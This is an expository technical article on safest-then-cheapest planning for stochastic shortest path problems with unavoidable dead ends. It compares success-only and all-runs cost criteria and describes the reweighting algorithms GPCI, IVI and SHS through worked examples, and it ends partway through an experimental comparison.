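# Safest-then-cheapest planning in stochastic shortest path problems with dead ends

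## Goals, costs and dead ends

Safest-then-cheapest planning is a way to choose actions when outcomes are uncertain and even the best plan may fail. It ranks plans by their probability of reaching a goal and compares costs only when those probabilities are equal. The method extends the stochastic shortest path problem, a standard model in probabilistic planning, to cases where a bad outcome can make the goal permanently unreachable, as when a robot falls down a staircase or the money runs out halfway through a job.

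### The stochastic shortest path problem

A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and one or more goal states. Taking action a in state s costs C(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). Because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, an SSP is a kind of Markov decision process (MDP). MDPs are the general model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. Once the process enters a goal state, it stays there and incurs no further cost. Most work also fixes a start state, s0.

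A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Carrying out a policy once from the start state produces a run, which succeeds if it reaches a goal and fails otherwise. Since chance decides the outcomes, one policy can produce cheap runs and expensive ones, and planners judge a policy π by its expected cost, the average over all of them:

Jπ(s) = E[ C(S0, A0) + C(S1, A1) + C(S2, A2) + … ], with S0 = s

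St and At are the state and action at step t. A policy is proper if it reaches a goal from the start state with probability 1, and improper otherwise.

The classical theory requires that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost. Papers as recent as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) still adopt both conditions. The second condition rules out zero-cost loops. If a robot could circle forever at zero cost, circling would cost less than any route to the goal, and a cost minimizer would never arrive. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) point out in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* that because this condition is hard to check directly, most solvers make the slightly stronger assumption that every action outside the goal has a positive cost.

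Under these conditions the lowest attainable expected cost, J*, is the unique solution of the Bellman equation. It equals 0 at the goals, and at every other state

J*(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the best expected cost from a state is the cost of the best next action plus the average of the best expected costs from wherever that action leads. An optimal policy takes, in each state, an action that attains the minimum.

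For example, a robot's goal might be to open a shut door. Pushing costs 1 and opens the door half the time; otherwise the door stays shut. Turning a crank costs 3 and always works. If the robot keeps pushing until the door opens, its expected cost J satisfies J = 1 + 0.5 J, so J = 2. This is less than the crank's cost of 3, so J* at the door is 2. Value iteration, the basic algorithm for SSPs, finds the same answer by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Starting from 0, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

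### Dead ends

Suppose the push now opens the door with probability 0.5, leaves it as it was with probability 0.4, and jams the lock with probability 0.1. Once the lock jams, the robot cannot open the door.

The goal probability Pπ(s) is the probability that a run of policy π from state s ever enters a goal state. P*(s) is the highest goal probability that any policy attains from s, and pmax is P* at the start state. A dead end is a state with P*(s) = 0, which means that no policy has a chance of reaching a goal from it. The jammed door is a dead end. Some runs from the shut door also fail, but it is not a dead end because pushing can still succeed. Similarly, a robot that walks in circles never reaches the goal, but its position is not a dead end if a better policy could reach the goal from there. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) calls a state "a dead-end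 for" a particular policy if that policy has no chance of reaching a goal from it.

Dead ends matter much less when a policy can avoid them. The original door problem had no dead ends. With the jamming lock and the crank, a dead end exists, but the robot can avoid it by turning the crank, at a cost of 3. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) treats this avoidable case as a mild extension of the SSP. Value iteration over the whole state space no longer converges, because a dead end has no finite cost. Suitably adapted methods that search outward from the start state still find the cheapest proper policy, because their cost estimates for dead ends keep rising until the search abandons every action that risks reaching one.

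Without the crank, the robot can only push. Its probability P of reaching the goal satisfies P = 0.5 + 0.4 P, so pmax is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because pmax is below 1, no proper policy exists and the dead end is unavoidable.

This last situation is common. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, trace it to limited resources and to actions that can fail until no options remain. In their budgeted problems, each action reduces the remaining budget, and a state with a negative budget counts as a dead end. A budget can therefore create dead ends in a problem that otherwise has none. If the robot at the original door, where pushing never jams the lock, has a budget of 2, the crank exceeds its budget, and two pushes open the door with probability 0.75. Most of the 21 standard test problems that Kolobov, Mausam and Weld used in their experiments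 also had dead ends that no policy could be sure of avoiding.

### Why expected cost stops ranking plans

Suppose the robot without a crank can also pick the lock, once, for a cost of 4. Picking opens the door with probability 0.95 and jams it with probability 0.05, so it is safer than pushing, which leads to a jammed door with probability 1/6. We can't use expected cost to decide whether the extra safety is worth the cost of picking, because it is infinite for both policies. At the jammed door the robot keeps trying at a cost of 1 per attempt, so the Bellman equation there is J = 1 + J, which has no finite solution. Any positive probability of reaching this state makes the expected cost infinite. After a thousand steps, the expected total cost is about 168 for pushing and 54 for picking, and both totals continue to grow without limit.

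*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in general form. If a policy has a positive chance of entering a region where the minimum cost is infinite, its expected total cost is infinite. When every policy has such a chance, minimizing expected cost cannot distinguish between them.

One of several possible repairs is to compare the average cost per step over an endless run, which in the example is 1/6 for pushing and 0.05 for picking. Kolobov and colleagues mentioned this option in 2011 but knew of no efficient search methods for it. The average also ignores the cost of reaching the goal in a successful run.

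One could instead stop accumulating cost once a run reaches a dead end. Every cost is then finite, but minimizing expected cost can favor failure. If a jammed door adds no further cost, pushing has an expected cost of 1.67 and picking has a cost of 4, so an action that immediately wrecks the lock at a cost of 0.5 is preferred to both. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with a cost-free dead end and a risky action that has a negative cost. Minimizing expected cost selects the policy that takes this action, even though it reaches the goal with probability 0.05 and two other policies reach it with probability 0.95.

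The most familiar fix is discounting, which multiplies each later cost by another factor γ between 0 and 1 so that even an endless series of costs has a finite sum. As a side effect, this gives failure a finite cost. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to 10. Suppose a robot must choose between an action that costs 1 and is certain to jam the lock, and one that costs 11 and is certain to open the door. It would jam the lock, because the total discounted cost of doing so is only 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. This preference results from the value of γ, not from anyone's judgment that an open door is worth less than 11. Teichteil-Königsbuch similarly objects that the discounted criterion always has a solution, but that solution may not maximize the probability of reaching the goal.

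### Ranking by pairs

Safest-then-cheapest planning keeps the two quantities apart. It describes a policy at a state by an ordered pair,

( Pπ(s), Kπ(s) )

where K is a measure of cost that stays finite when runs can fail. Policy π′ ranks above policy π if

Pπ′(s) > Pπ(s), or Pπ′(s) = Pπ(s) and Kπ′(s) < Kπ(s).

This is called the lexicographic criterion because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, with ties broken by the second. K is either the success-only cost, which averages over successful runs alone, or the all-runs cost, which counts every run until it reaches the goal or its first dead end. If neither policy can reach the goal, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld set both cost entries to 0, so the policies tie.

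Suppose three policies have the goal probability and cost pairs (0.95, 40), (0.95, 25) and (0.949, 1). The policy with (0.95, 25) ranks first, followed by (0.95, 40) and then (0.949, 1). Cost matters only between policies with exactly equal goal probabilities, so a lower cost never makes up for a lower goal probability, however small the difference. The max-prob policies, which attain pmax, therefore rank above all others, and cost determines the order among them.

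If a proper policy exists, pmax is 1, the safest policies are the proper ones, and the cheapest of them is the usual SSP solution. For problems with unavoidable dead ends, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld show that when success-only cost is the second criterion, a single policy with one fixed action per state is best from every state. They contrast this with multi-objective planning, which returns all the policies that no other policy beats on every count. The user then has to choose the trade-off, and finding the whole set takes a lot of computation.

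### Where the criterion came from

Ranking the goal above cost is older than the formal criterion. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied robots among traps such as steep slopes outdoors and staircases indoors. They observed that reaching the goal is often the primary objective there and travel time a secondary one, a ranking they had already described in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2000). They asked which representations of the problem preserve that ranking. If each action has a cost and costs are not discounted, the plan with the lowest expected total cost is certain to reach the goal, provided some plan is. Discounting removes this guarantee. Even without discounting, the guarantee does not cover problems with unavoidable dead ends, because no plan is certain to reach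 the goal in them.

Max-Prob planning covers those problems by ignoring cost. Kolobov and colleagues, who formalized it in 2011, give every action a cost of 0 and the goal a reward of 1, so that a policy's expected reward is its probability of reaching the goal. Their motivating example is shutting down a nuclear reactor. Engineers would find it hard to assign a cost to inserting a control rod, and harder still to assign one to a failed shutdown, but they need neither figure to maximize the probability of success. Planning competitions of the time also scored entrants by how often they reached the goal. But a planner that ignores cost rates a direct shutdown the same as one that first lowers and raises the rods a hundred times, if both succeed equally often.

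Two formulations from 2012 restored cost as the second objective, after the probability of reaching the goal. Teichteil-Königsbuch introduced the stochastic safest and shortest path problem, S3P. He noted that people already evaluated planners on both success rate and cost, but he knew of no method that optimized the two together. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld introduced iSSPUDE, the SSP with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty for entering them. Both formulations use success-only cost, and they are the same problem when all action costs are positive. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017) proposed minimum cost given maximum probability, or MCMP, which keeps the first objective but uses all-runs cost for the second. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* still names iSSPUDE and MCMP as ways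 to handle problems in which no policy is sure to reach the goal.

### Failure beyond price, and failure with one

Whether a strict ranking is appropriate depends on how bad failure is for the person planning. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld illustrate this with two journeys. The first is an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, so if climbers consider their lives priceless, every plan has an infinite expected cost. It then makes sense to look for the plan most likely to succeed, and to compare how much money plans require only when they are equally likely to succeed.

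"Safest" in this literature means most likely to reach the goal, and the lexicographic criterion treats all failures alike, whether the climbers die or turn back. A party that stays at base camp forever loses nobody, but its probability of reaching the summit is 0, so the criterion ranks its plan below every attempt with any chance of success, however deadly. Planners who care most about survival have to include it in the goal. If the goal is for everyone to be alive at the end of the season, staying in camp may well be the best plan.

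The second journey is to a concert in another city. The traveller bought an expensive ticket but remembers the concert only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but it would be enormously expensive. A scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper, but the traveller may well miss the connection and therefore the concert. The traveller would then lose the price of the ticket, and Kolobov, Mausam and Weld conclude that a rational traveller takes the scheduled flight.

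Suppose the ticket is worth 300, the jet costs 8,000 and arrives in time with probability 0.99, and the scheduled flight costs 200 and arrives in time with probability 0.8. If a missed concert counts as a loss of 300, the expected cost is 8,003 for the jet and 260 for the scheduled flight. Under the lexicographic criterion, the traveller still takes the jet, spending an extra 7,800 to raise the chance of attending a concert worth 300 by 19 percentage points. Adding a finite penalty for failure to the fare models this traveller better.

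## Choosing which cost to minimize second

A modeller who ranks policies by goal probability must still decide how to compare the costs of those that tie. When even the safest policies sometimes fail, the modeller can average cost over only the runs that reach a goal (success-only cost) or over every run (all-runs cost), and this choice can change which policy ranks first. In an ordinary SSP, the two averages are equal for any proper policy because every run reaches a goal.

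### The two objectives

For a policy π followed from the start state, the success-only cost is a conditional expectation:

Ksucc(π) = E[ total cost | the run reaches a goal ]

S3P and iSSPUDE minimize Ksucc(π) over the max-prob policies. To calculate Ksucc, one multiplies the cost of each successful run by its probability, adds up the results and divides by the policy's goal probability:

Ksucc(π) = E[ total cost × 1goal ] / P(π)

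Here 1goal equals 1 if the run reaches a goal and 0 if it fails.

For all-runs cost, let T be the step at which a run first enters either a goal or a dead end. Then

Kall(π) = E[ C(S0, A0) + C(S1, A1) + … + C(ST−1, AT−1) ]

MCMP minimizes Kall(π) over the same max-prob policies. Kall(π) includes the full cost of the action that takes the run into a dead end, but no costs after that.

The two measures are sometimes equal, as they are for the robot that can only push. Each push opens the door with probability 0.5 and jams it with probability 0.1, so each push ends the run with probability 0.6. The number of pushes is independent of whether the run succeeds. Successful and failed runs therefore both average 1.67 pushes, and both measures equal 1.67.

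The success-only and all-runs costs differ slightly in the example that Teichteil-Königsbuch used to introduce S3P, where two policies tie at the maximum goal probability of 0.95. The better policy reaches the goal at a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and at a cost of 2 with probability 0.05. It enters a dead end at a cost of 2 with probability 0.05. Its success-only cost is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95, or about 1.05, and its all-runs cost is 1.1. The other policy costs 1 more on every run, which gives 2.05 and 2.1, so it is worse under both criteria. (Teichteil-Königsbuch prints 1.85 for its success-only cost, but the division he gives, 1.95/0.95, comes to 2.05.) None of these figures would change if staying in the dead end cost 1 per step instead of nothing.

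Papers differ on when to stop counting the cost of a failed run. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* stops once the policy in use has no chance of reaching the goal, even if another policy still could. The stopping point makes no difference for max-prob policies, but it starts to matter when a planner accepts a goal probability below pmax. If a max-prob policy could bring a run to a state where it had no chance but another policy did, switching to the other policy there would raise the goal probability above pmax, which is impossible. For the same reason, a max-prob policy cannot keep a run circling forever among states that are not dead ends. Its runs therefore reach a goal or a dead end with probability 1, and its all-runs cost is finite.

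### Reasons to count only successful runs

Before S3P, a planner facing unavoidable dead ends could minimize discounted cost over all runs. Teichteil-Königsbuch objected that this method "uselessly (and regrettably)" counts the costs of failed runs. He also proved that success-only cost is finite for every policy with one fixed action per state, whatever the structure of the problem, even if some loops have negative costs.

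One of his experiments shows how failed runs can distort a plan. An agent crosses a grid to a goal by one of two routes, each with two doors. Whenever the agent crosses a door, the goal disappears with probability 0.25, so both routes have the same goal probability. The route through doors D3 and D4 costs less as long as the goal remains, but if the goal disappears there, every later move costs an extra 3, compared with an extra 1 on the route through D1 and D2. Two standard algorithms that minimized discounted cost over all runs found the maximum goal probability, but their success-only cost was far above the optimum because they chose the route through D1 and D2, where failed runs cost less.

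This result is a stronger objection to discounted totals than to MCMP. The surcharges begin only after the agent enters a dead end and can no longer reach the goal, and MCMP's all-runs cost also ignores them. S3P and MCMP still disagree about how to treat the money or time a run uses before it reaches a dead end.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (2026), argue that in many safety-critical tasks this earlier cost has no operational value either. In their example of a fleet of firefighting drones, a drone that crashes after ten seconds of flight has done nothing to put out the fire. The operator cares how many drones arrive and how quickly. If two plans bring the same share of the fleet to the fire, the operator will want the one with the shorter average flight among the drones that arrive,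 and success-only cost measures that average.

They also warn that an average over all runs can reward cheap failures. In their example, a safe plan always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky plan reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after spending 5. If each failure carries a penalty of 10, the risky plan has an expected cost of

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

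and a planner that minimizes this figure takes the risky plan, although it succeeds less often and costs more when it does succeed. MCMP would not make this mistake. It compares goal probabilities first, so the safe plan wins before cost comes into it. Under MCMP, cheap failures can help a plan only against another plan that fails equally often.

### Reasons to count every run

Many costs arise whether or not a run succeeds. A firm pays for the wages and electricity used in a failed run, but success-only cost leaves them out. Trevizan and colleagues write that MCMP "accurately accounts for the cost and risk of reaching dead-ends" and suggest that it may be a more natural criterion than its predecessors.

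S3P weights each cost according to the chance that the run will still succeed, so costs in difficult situations count for less but are not all ignored. Suppose that pmax is 0.5 and that 10% of runs reach a state in which a repair costs 100 and rescues the run with probability 0.01. The repair adds 10 to the all-runs cost. Only one run in 1,000 includes the repair and then succeeds. Because half of all runs succeed, this is one successful run in 500, so the repair adds 0.2 to the success-only cost.

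Under either criterion, the planner must attempt the repair if it is the only remaining chance of reaching the goal, because skipping it would lower the goal probability. Suppose another repair is equally likely to work but costs 50. Choosing it lowers the all-runs cost by 5 and the success-only cost by 0.1. If it also added 0.2 in other costs to each successful run, the planner would reject it under S3P but still choose it under MCMP.

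An average over all runs also suits a problem studied in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*. An adversary tries to break a policy by overriding some of its decisions, as when wind pushes a drone to the right when it tries to move up. The policy breaks when its goal probability no longer meets a required threshold. Each disturbance has a cost of 1, and one measure of resilience is the smallest expected number of disturbances that breaks the policy. In a small example with a threshold of 0.4, that number is 1.1. The adversary overrides the decision in the first state every time and the decision in a later state with probability 0.2. Each override counts as a disturbance whether or not the run would have reached the goal without it, so an average over a selected group of runs would understate the number of disturbances needed.

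### A problem where the criteria disagree

Suppose a problem has only two max-prob policies, A and B, and both reach the goal with probability 1/3. The success-only cost is 16/3 for A and 4 for B, so S3P chooses B. The all-runs cost is 10/3 for A and 4 for B, so MCMP chooses A.

The reversal comes from the failed runs, which cost 7/3 on average for A and 4 for B. A third of A's runs succeed, at an average cost of 16/3, so they contribute 16/9 to its all-runs cost of 10/3. The failed runs contribute the remaining 14/9, and dividing by their two-thirds share of runs gives 7/3. For B, the successful runs contribute 4/3 and the failed runs 8/3, and the same division gives 4.

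If each policy runs nine times, with three successes and six failures at these average costs, the total costs are as follows.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Three successful runs | 16 | 12 |
| Six failed runs | 14 | 24 |
| All nine runs | 30 | 36 |
| Average successful run | 16/3 | 4 |
| Average failed run | 7/3 | 4 |
| Average over all runs | 10/3 | 4 |

B's average cost is lower than A's by 4/3 on successful runs but higher by 5/3 on failed runs, which are twice as common. S3P minimizes only the average cost of successful runs (the first row of the table), so it selects B. MCMP minimizes the average cost over all runs (the third row), so it selects A, whose lower cost on failed runs outweighs its higher cost on successful ones.

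The disagreement depends on how often the policies fail. Suppose the average costs of successful and failed runs stayed the same but both policies reached the goal with probability p. A would have the lower all-runs cost only if

(1 − p) × 5/3 > p × 4/3

which holds when p is below 5/9. If both policies succeeded more often than that, MCMP would choose B too.

If a firm can start again after each failure and keeps going until one run succeeds, it needs three runs on average and pays an average total of 10 under A and 12 under B. B's successful run costs only 4, but the two failures before it cost another 8. In general, the expected cost of trying until the first success is Kall(π) / P(π), provided each attempt starts afresh and a failure does not prevent the next one. Since all max-prob policies have the same P(π), the policy with the lowest all-runs cost also has the lowest expected cost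 per success.

### How the two costs are related

The calculation for A and B works for any max-prob policy. Write Kfail(π) for the average cost of its failed runs, each cut at its first dead end. A fraction pmax of runs succeed and a fraction 1 − pmax fail, so

Kall(π) = pmax × Ksucc(π) + (1 − pmax) × Kfail(π)

For policy A, this is 1/3 × 16/3 + 2/3 × 7/3 = 10/3. For the better policy in Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, it is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.1. The identity shows that S3P and MCMP rank policies in the same order whenever failed runs have the same average cost under every max-prob policy. This happens, for example, when a run can fail only at the first step and every first action costs the same.

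Now let V(S3P) be the lowest success-only cost of any max-prob policy, and V(MCMP) the lowest all-runs cost. Let πM be a policy that attains V(MCMP). If no action has a negative cost, its failed runs cost at least 0, and dropping them from the identity gives

V(MCMP) ≥ pmax × Ksucc(πM)

The success-only cost of πM cannot be lower than the lowest one available, which is V(S3P). It follows that

pmax × V(S3P) ≤ V(MCMP)

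In the problem with policies A and B, the bound is 1/3 × 4, or 4/3, below the actual V(MCMP) of 10/3. The difference of 2 consists of 14/9 from A's failed runs and 4/9 from A's successful runs costing more than B's. The bound is exact only when an MCMP-optimal policy is also optimal for S3P and its failed runs cost nothing. With negative costs the bound may not hold, because a failed run can then have a negative total cost and lower the all-runs cost.

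Although it is loose here, the bound is useful to someone who has already computed an S3P policy, πS, and wants to know whether it is worth solving the problem again under MCMP. Evaluating πS gives its all-runs cost, and V(MCMP) must lie somewhere between pmax × V(S3P) and that figure. By the identity, the width of this range is

(1 − pmax) × Kfail(πS)

Switching to another max-prob policy can reduce the all-runs cost by at most the width of this range. For policy B the width is 8/3, and switching to A saves 2/3. If pmax were 0.99 and the failed runs of πS cost 40 on average, switching could save at most 0.4 per run.

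When pmax is 1, failed runs have probability 0 and the second term of the identity is zero. The success-only cost then equals the all-runs cost for every max-prob policy, so S3P and MCMP agree. They can still disagree when pmax is only close to 1. In one of Teichteil-Königsbuch's test problems, a car risks flat tires on a triangular road network, and the highest goal probability is very slightly below 1. In such a problem, two policies with nearly equal success-only costs could rank in the opposite order once failed runs are counted. The choice between them would matter little unless failed runs had extremely high costs.

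### Who pays for the failed runs

When pmax is clearly below 1, the right second objective depends on whether whoever bears the cost also bears it for failed runs. If so, use of all-runs cost is appropriate. Success-only cost is appropriate if they bear the cost only when a run succeeds, or if the quantity has no meaning for a failed run.

Wages, fuel, electricity and materials usually belong in all-runs cost, because they must be paid for whatever the outcome. Time to delivery usually belongs in success-only cost, because a parcel that never arrives has no delivery time. Suppose a client pays a contractor's expenses only for completed jobs, and the contractor absorbs the rest. The client would prefer policy B, which costs 4 per completed job, to policy A, which costs 16/3. But the contractor's crews would use resources worth 10/3 per attempt under A and 4 under B, so someone minimizing total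 resource use would choose A.

The answer can also depend on what C measures, even for a single operator. If C is the time a firefighting drone takes to arrive, Roche and colleagues are right that a crashed drone's flight time should not count. If C is the fuel the fleet burns, all-runs cost fits better, because the fire service has paid for the crashed drone's fuel too. Neither measure includes the price of the drone itself unless the modeller adds a charge for the damage when a drone enters a dead end.

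Some problems contain both kinds of cost. Suppose the fire service cares about fuel on every flight and about arrival time on the flights that succeed, and is willing to pay w for each minute saved on a successful flight. Its expected cost per flight is

(average fuel cost over all runs) + w × pmax × (average arrival time over successful runs)

The factor pmax is included because only that share of flights has an arrival time. If the service instead combined fuel and time into one cost and minimized its success-only average, it would ignore the fuel used by crashed drones. If it minimized the all-runs average of that combined cost, it would credit a plan for crashing drones sooner, even when an earlier crash saved no fuel.

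## Computing the plan when only successful runs count

Success-only cost is hard to minimize directly because an action's cost counts only if the run later succeeds, which is unknown when the action is chosen. The 2012 papers on S3P and iSSPUDE both solve two simpler problems in sequence instead. The first is to find the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state, ignoring cost. The second is an SSP without dead ends, constructed so that its ordinary expected cost equals the success-only cost of the original problem.

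### The two stages

The whole procedure has four steps, of which the first belongs to stage one and the rest to stage two.

1. Compute P*(s) for every state that the process can reach from the start state. P* is 1 at the goals, and at every other state it satisfies

   P*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′)

   Start with 1 at the goals and 0 everywhere else, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The values rise toward P*.

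2. Delete the dead ends. In each remaining state, keep only the actions that preserve P*, which are those with

   Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′) = P*(s)

3. Replace the probability of each remaining transition with

   T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

4. Solve the resulting SSP with the original costs. Its optimal cost K* is 0 at the goals, and elsewhere

   K*(s) = min over the kept actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T′(s, a, s′) K*(s′) ]

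   The finished policy takes, in each state, an action that attains this minimum.

Step 2 enforces the first objective by deleting every action that lowers the best remaining chance of success, since no later choice can make up the loss. The test checks an equality, so it needs a tolerance in floating-point arithmetic. The same equality guarantees that the new probabilities in step 3 add up to 1 for each action that is kept, whereas for a deleted action they would add up to less.

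When the robot can only push the door, each push opens it with probability 0.5, jams it with probability 0.1 and leaves it shut with probability 0.4. Step 1 gives the shut door values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and so on, which approach P* = 5/6. P* is 1 once the door is open and 0 once it is jammed, so step 3 changes the probability of opening to 0.5 × 1 / (5/6) = 0.6 and the probability of jamming to 0. The probability that the door stays shut remains 0.4, because P* is the same before and after such a push. Step 4 then gives K = 1 + 0.4 K, so the robot's success-only cost K is about 1.67.

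Teichteil-Königsbuch also lets the cost of an action depend on the state it leads to. C(s, a) in step 4 is then the average of those costs under the new probabilities, not the old ones.

### Why the reweighting conditions on success

Suppose a max-prob policy takes action a in state s. The probability that a run from s moves to s′ and then succeeds is T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′). The probability that it succeeds by any route is P*(s). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of moving to s′ given that the run succeeds, which is T′.

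The same holds for whole runs. Take a run that passes through s0, s1, …, sn and ends at a goal. Its probability in the reweighted problem is its original probability multiplied by

P*(s1)/P*(s0) × P*(s2)/P*(s1) × … × P*(sn)/P*(sn−1)

Everything cancels except P*(sn), which is 1, and P*(s0), which is pmax, so every successful run is 1/pmax times as likely as before. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) derive two results from this in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*. A policy made of P*-preserving actions reaches the goal in the reweighted problem with probability Pπ(s0)/pmax, so it succeeds there with certainty if and only if it is a max-prob policy in the original problem. For a max-prob policy, the expected number of steps in the reweighted problem equals that in successful runs of the original. They prove this second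 result for steps and note that other positive costs can replace the step count.

The division by P* can't be replaced by deleting the transitions into dead ends and scaling up the rest until they add up to 1. For the door, that would change 0.5 and 0.4 to 5/9 and 4/9, and the cost would come out as 1.8 instead of 1.67. The error comes from leaving out later failures. If a push leaves the door shut, the lock can still jam on a later push, so such runs make up less than 4/9 of the successes.

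### A worked example with four actions

Teichteil-Königsbuch's introductory example has a start state I, an intermediate state s, a goal and a dead end. From I, action a1 costs 1 and action a2 costs 2. Both lead to the goal with probability 0.9 and to s with probability 0.1. Action a3 costs −1 and leads to the dead end with probability 0.9 and to s with probability 0.1. Action aI leaves the process at I. The only action at s costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability.

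P* is 0.5 at s. At I, the best actions give 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Testing each action at I against this value gives the following results.

| Action at I | Σ T × P* | Kept? | New transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | yes | goal 0.947, s 0.053 |
| a2 | 0.95 | yes | goal 0.947, s 0.053 |
| a3 | 0.05 | no | none |
| aI (wait) | 0.95 | yes | I 1 |

Runs that fail from s drop out of the average, so the probability of reaching the goal from s rises from 0.5 to 1, and K*(s) is therefore 1. From I, the cost of a1 is 1 + 0.053 × 1, or about 1.05, and that of a2 is about 2.05. These equal the success-only costs of the two policies, and the procedure selects a1.

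If the planner skipped step 2 and minimized success-only cost over all policies, it would choose a3. Successful runs that begin with a3 cost −1 + 1 = 0, which is less than 1.05, but only 5% of runs succeed.

### Actions that preserve P* without making progress

The waiting action passes the test in step 2 because the best chance of success after waiting is still 0.95, but a policy that always waits never reaches the goal. Longer loops have the same problem. A robot that can walk freely between two rooms has the same P* in both, so every move preserves P* and passes the test, even if the robot walks back and forth forever. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that every max-prob policy uses only P*-preserving actions, but the converse fails, so choosing arbitrarily among the kept actions may give a policy with a goal probability of 0.

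The problem in step 4 does not arise if every action has a positive cost. A policy that is not certain to reach the goal in the reweighted problem has some chance of continuing forever, so its expected cost is infinite. A max-prob policy with one fixed action per state has a finite expected cost. Minimizing expected cost therefore rules out every policy that might continue forever and leaves only max-prob policies.

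In the example, suppose that waiting costs 0.1 and value iteration starts from 0. The first ten updates at I raise the estimate from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, because waiting looks cheaper than acting while the estimate is too low. On the eleventh update, waiting would cost 1.1, so the update selects a1 at 1.05 and the value stops changing. If waiting is free, the estimate stays at 0 and the resulting policy waits forever. Starting from a high value does lead to 1.05 in that case, but a1 and waiting then tie, and the equation does not favor either.

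Teichteil-Königsbuch's convergence theorem therefore requires a strictly positive cost on every transition out of a non-goal state. His example breaks this condition because a3 has a negative cost and staying in the dead end is free, but step 2 deletes both, so only the cost of waiting matters. He also proves that an optimal policy with one fixed action per state exists whatever the costs are, but warns that there may be no practical way to compute it when some costs are zero or negative. iSSPUDE excludes free loops from the start by keeping the classical condition on improper policies.

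A modeller can add a small cost to each free action. If no cost is negative and the added cost is small enough, it only breaks ties in favor of policies that use fewer free actions. But a tiny cost slows value iteration that starts from 0. If waiting costs 0.001, the example takes 1,053 updates instead of 11. Alternatively, the modeller can merge the states of each free loop into one state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* uses this kind of merging before it solves an SSP to calculate how often an adversary must interfere to stop a policy from reaching its goal.

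### GPCI, IVI and SHS

GPCI (Goal-Probability and -Cost Iteration) is Teichteil-Königsbuch's implementation for S3P. It runs the updates for P* until they converge, then those for K*, with both functions starting at 0 outside the goals. For a given precision, its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, as it is for value iteration on an ordinary SSP. He omitted the proof that GPCI converges to an optimal policy from the paper because of its length. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues later published a proof for step counts, which takes about three pages.

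Kolobov and colleagues use the same reweighted SSP for iSSPUDE. Their Infinite-penalty Value Iteration (IVI) differs from GPCI mainly in stage one, where it accepts any starting values for P*. Because the equation for P* can have several solutions, the updates can settle on a wrong one. If the initial guess for state I in the example is 1, waiting appears to preserve a goal probability of 1, and no update changes it. When the values stop changing, IVI examines the graph formed by all the actions that currently look best. If this graph contains a trap, a loop that keeps a false value from being corrected, IVI eliminates it and resumes the updates.

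Steinmetz and colleagues confirm that a planner does not need this check if it starts from values that are too low. It can also skip the check in a problem without loops, whatever the starting values. If each action uses up part of a limited budget, for example, no run can return to an earlier state, so the equation for P* has only one solution.

GPCI and IVI update every state, which is impractical when there are too many to list. Staged Heuristic Search (SHS), the second algorithm for iSSPUDE, searches outward from the start state. It uses optimistic estimates, which never understate a state's goal probability or overstate its cost, so it can skip states that look unattractive even on those estimates. Stage one uses FRET, a search framework that Kolobov and colleagues published in 2011, and stage two can use any standard heuristic search for SSPs. The policy specifies actions only for the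 states it can visit.

Because SHS needs optimistic estimates, it cannot start stage one from 0, and FRET has to look for traps between searches. The estimates are also weak. Steinmetz and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the best available estimates were 0 for states already identified as dead ends and 1 for all others.

They tested many variants of stage one on 1,089 problems. Heuristic search raised coverage, the share of problems solved, by 9% even when the initial estimate was 1 for every state, and by 12% with dead-end detection. The largest gain, 32% on the problems with loops, came from a new version of FRET for problems in which the initial estimates carry little information. The 2012 running times for SHS, which used the original FRET, are therefore a poor guide to how fast a newer implementation could run.

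### GPCI against discounting

Teichteil-Königsbuch compared GPCI with three alternatives on six families of problems. Value iteration and LRTDP, a popular heuristic search algorithm, minimized expected cost over all runs. RFF, an earlier planner, is designed to reach the goal often and at low cost but guarantees neither. He evaluated every resulting policy by its goal probability and success-only cost, and reported results for one problem from each family. The relative results were the same on the other problems that all four algorithms could solve.

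The first two families, blocksworld and rectangle-tireworld, came from the International Planning Competition and have proper policies. On these, value iteration and LRTDP needed no discounting and matched GPCI, reaching the goal with probability 1 at the same cost. RFF was quick, but its policies cost far more than necessary.

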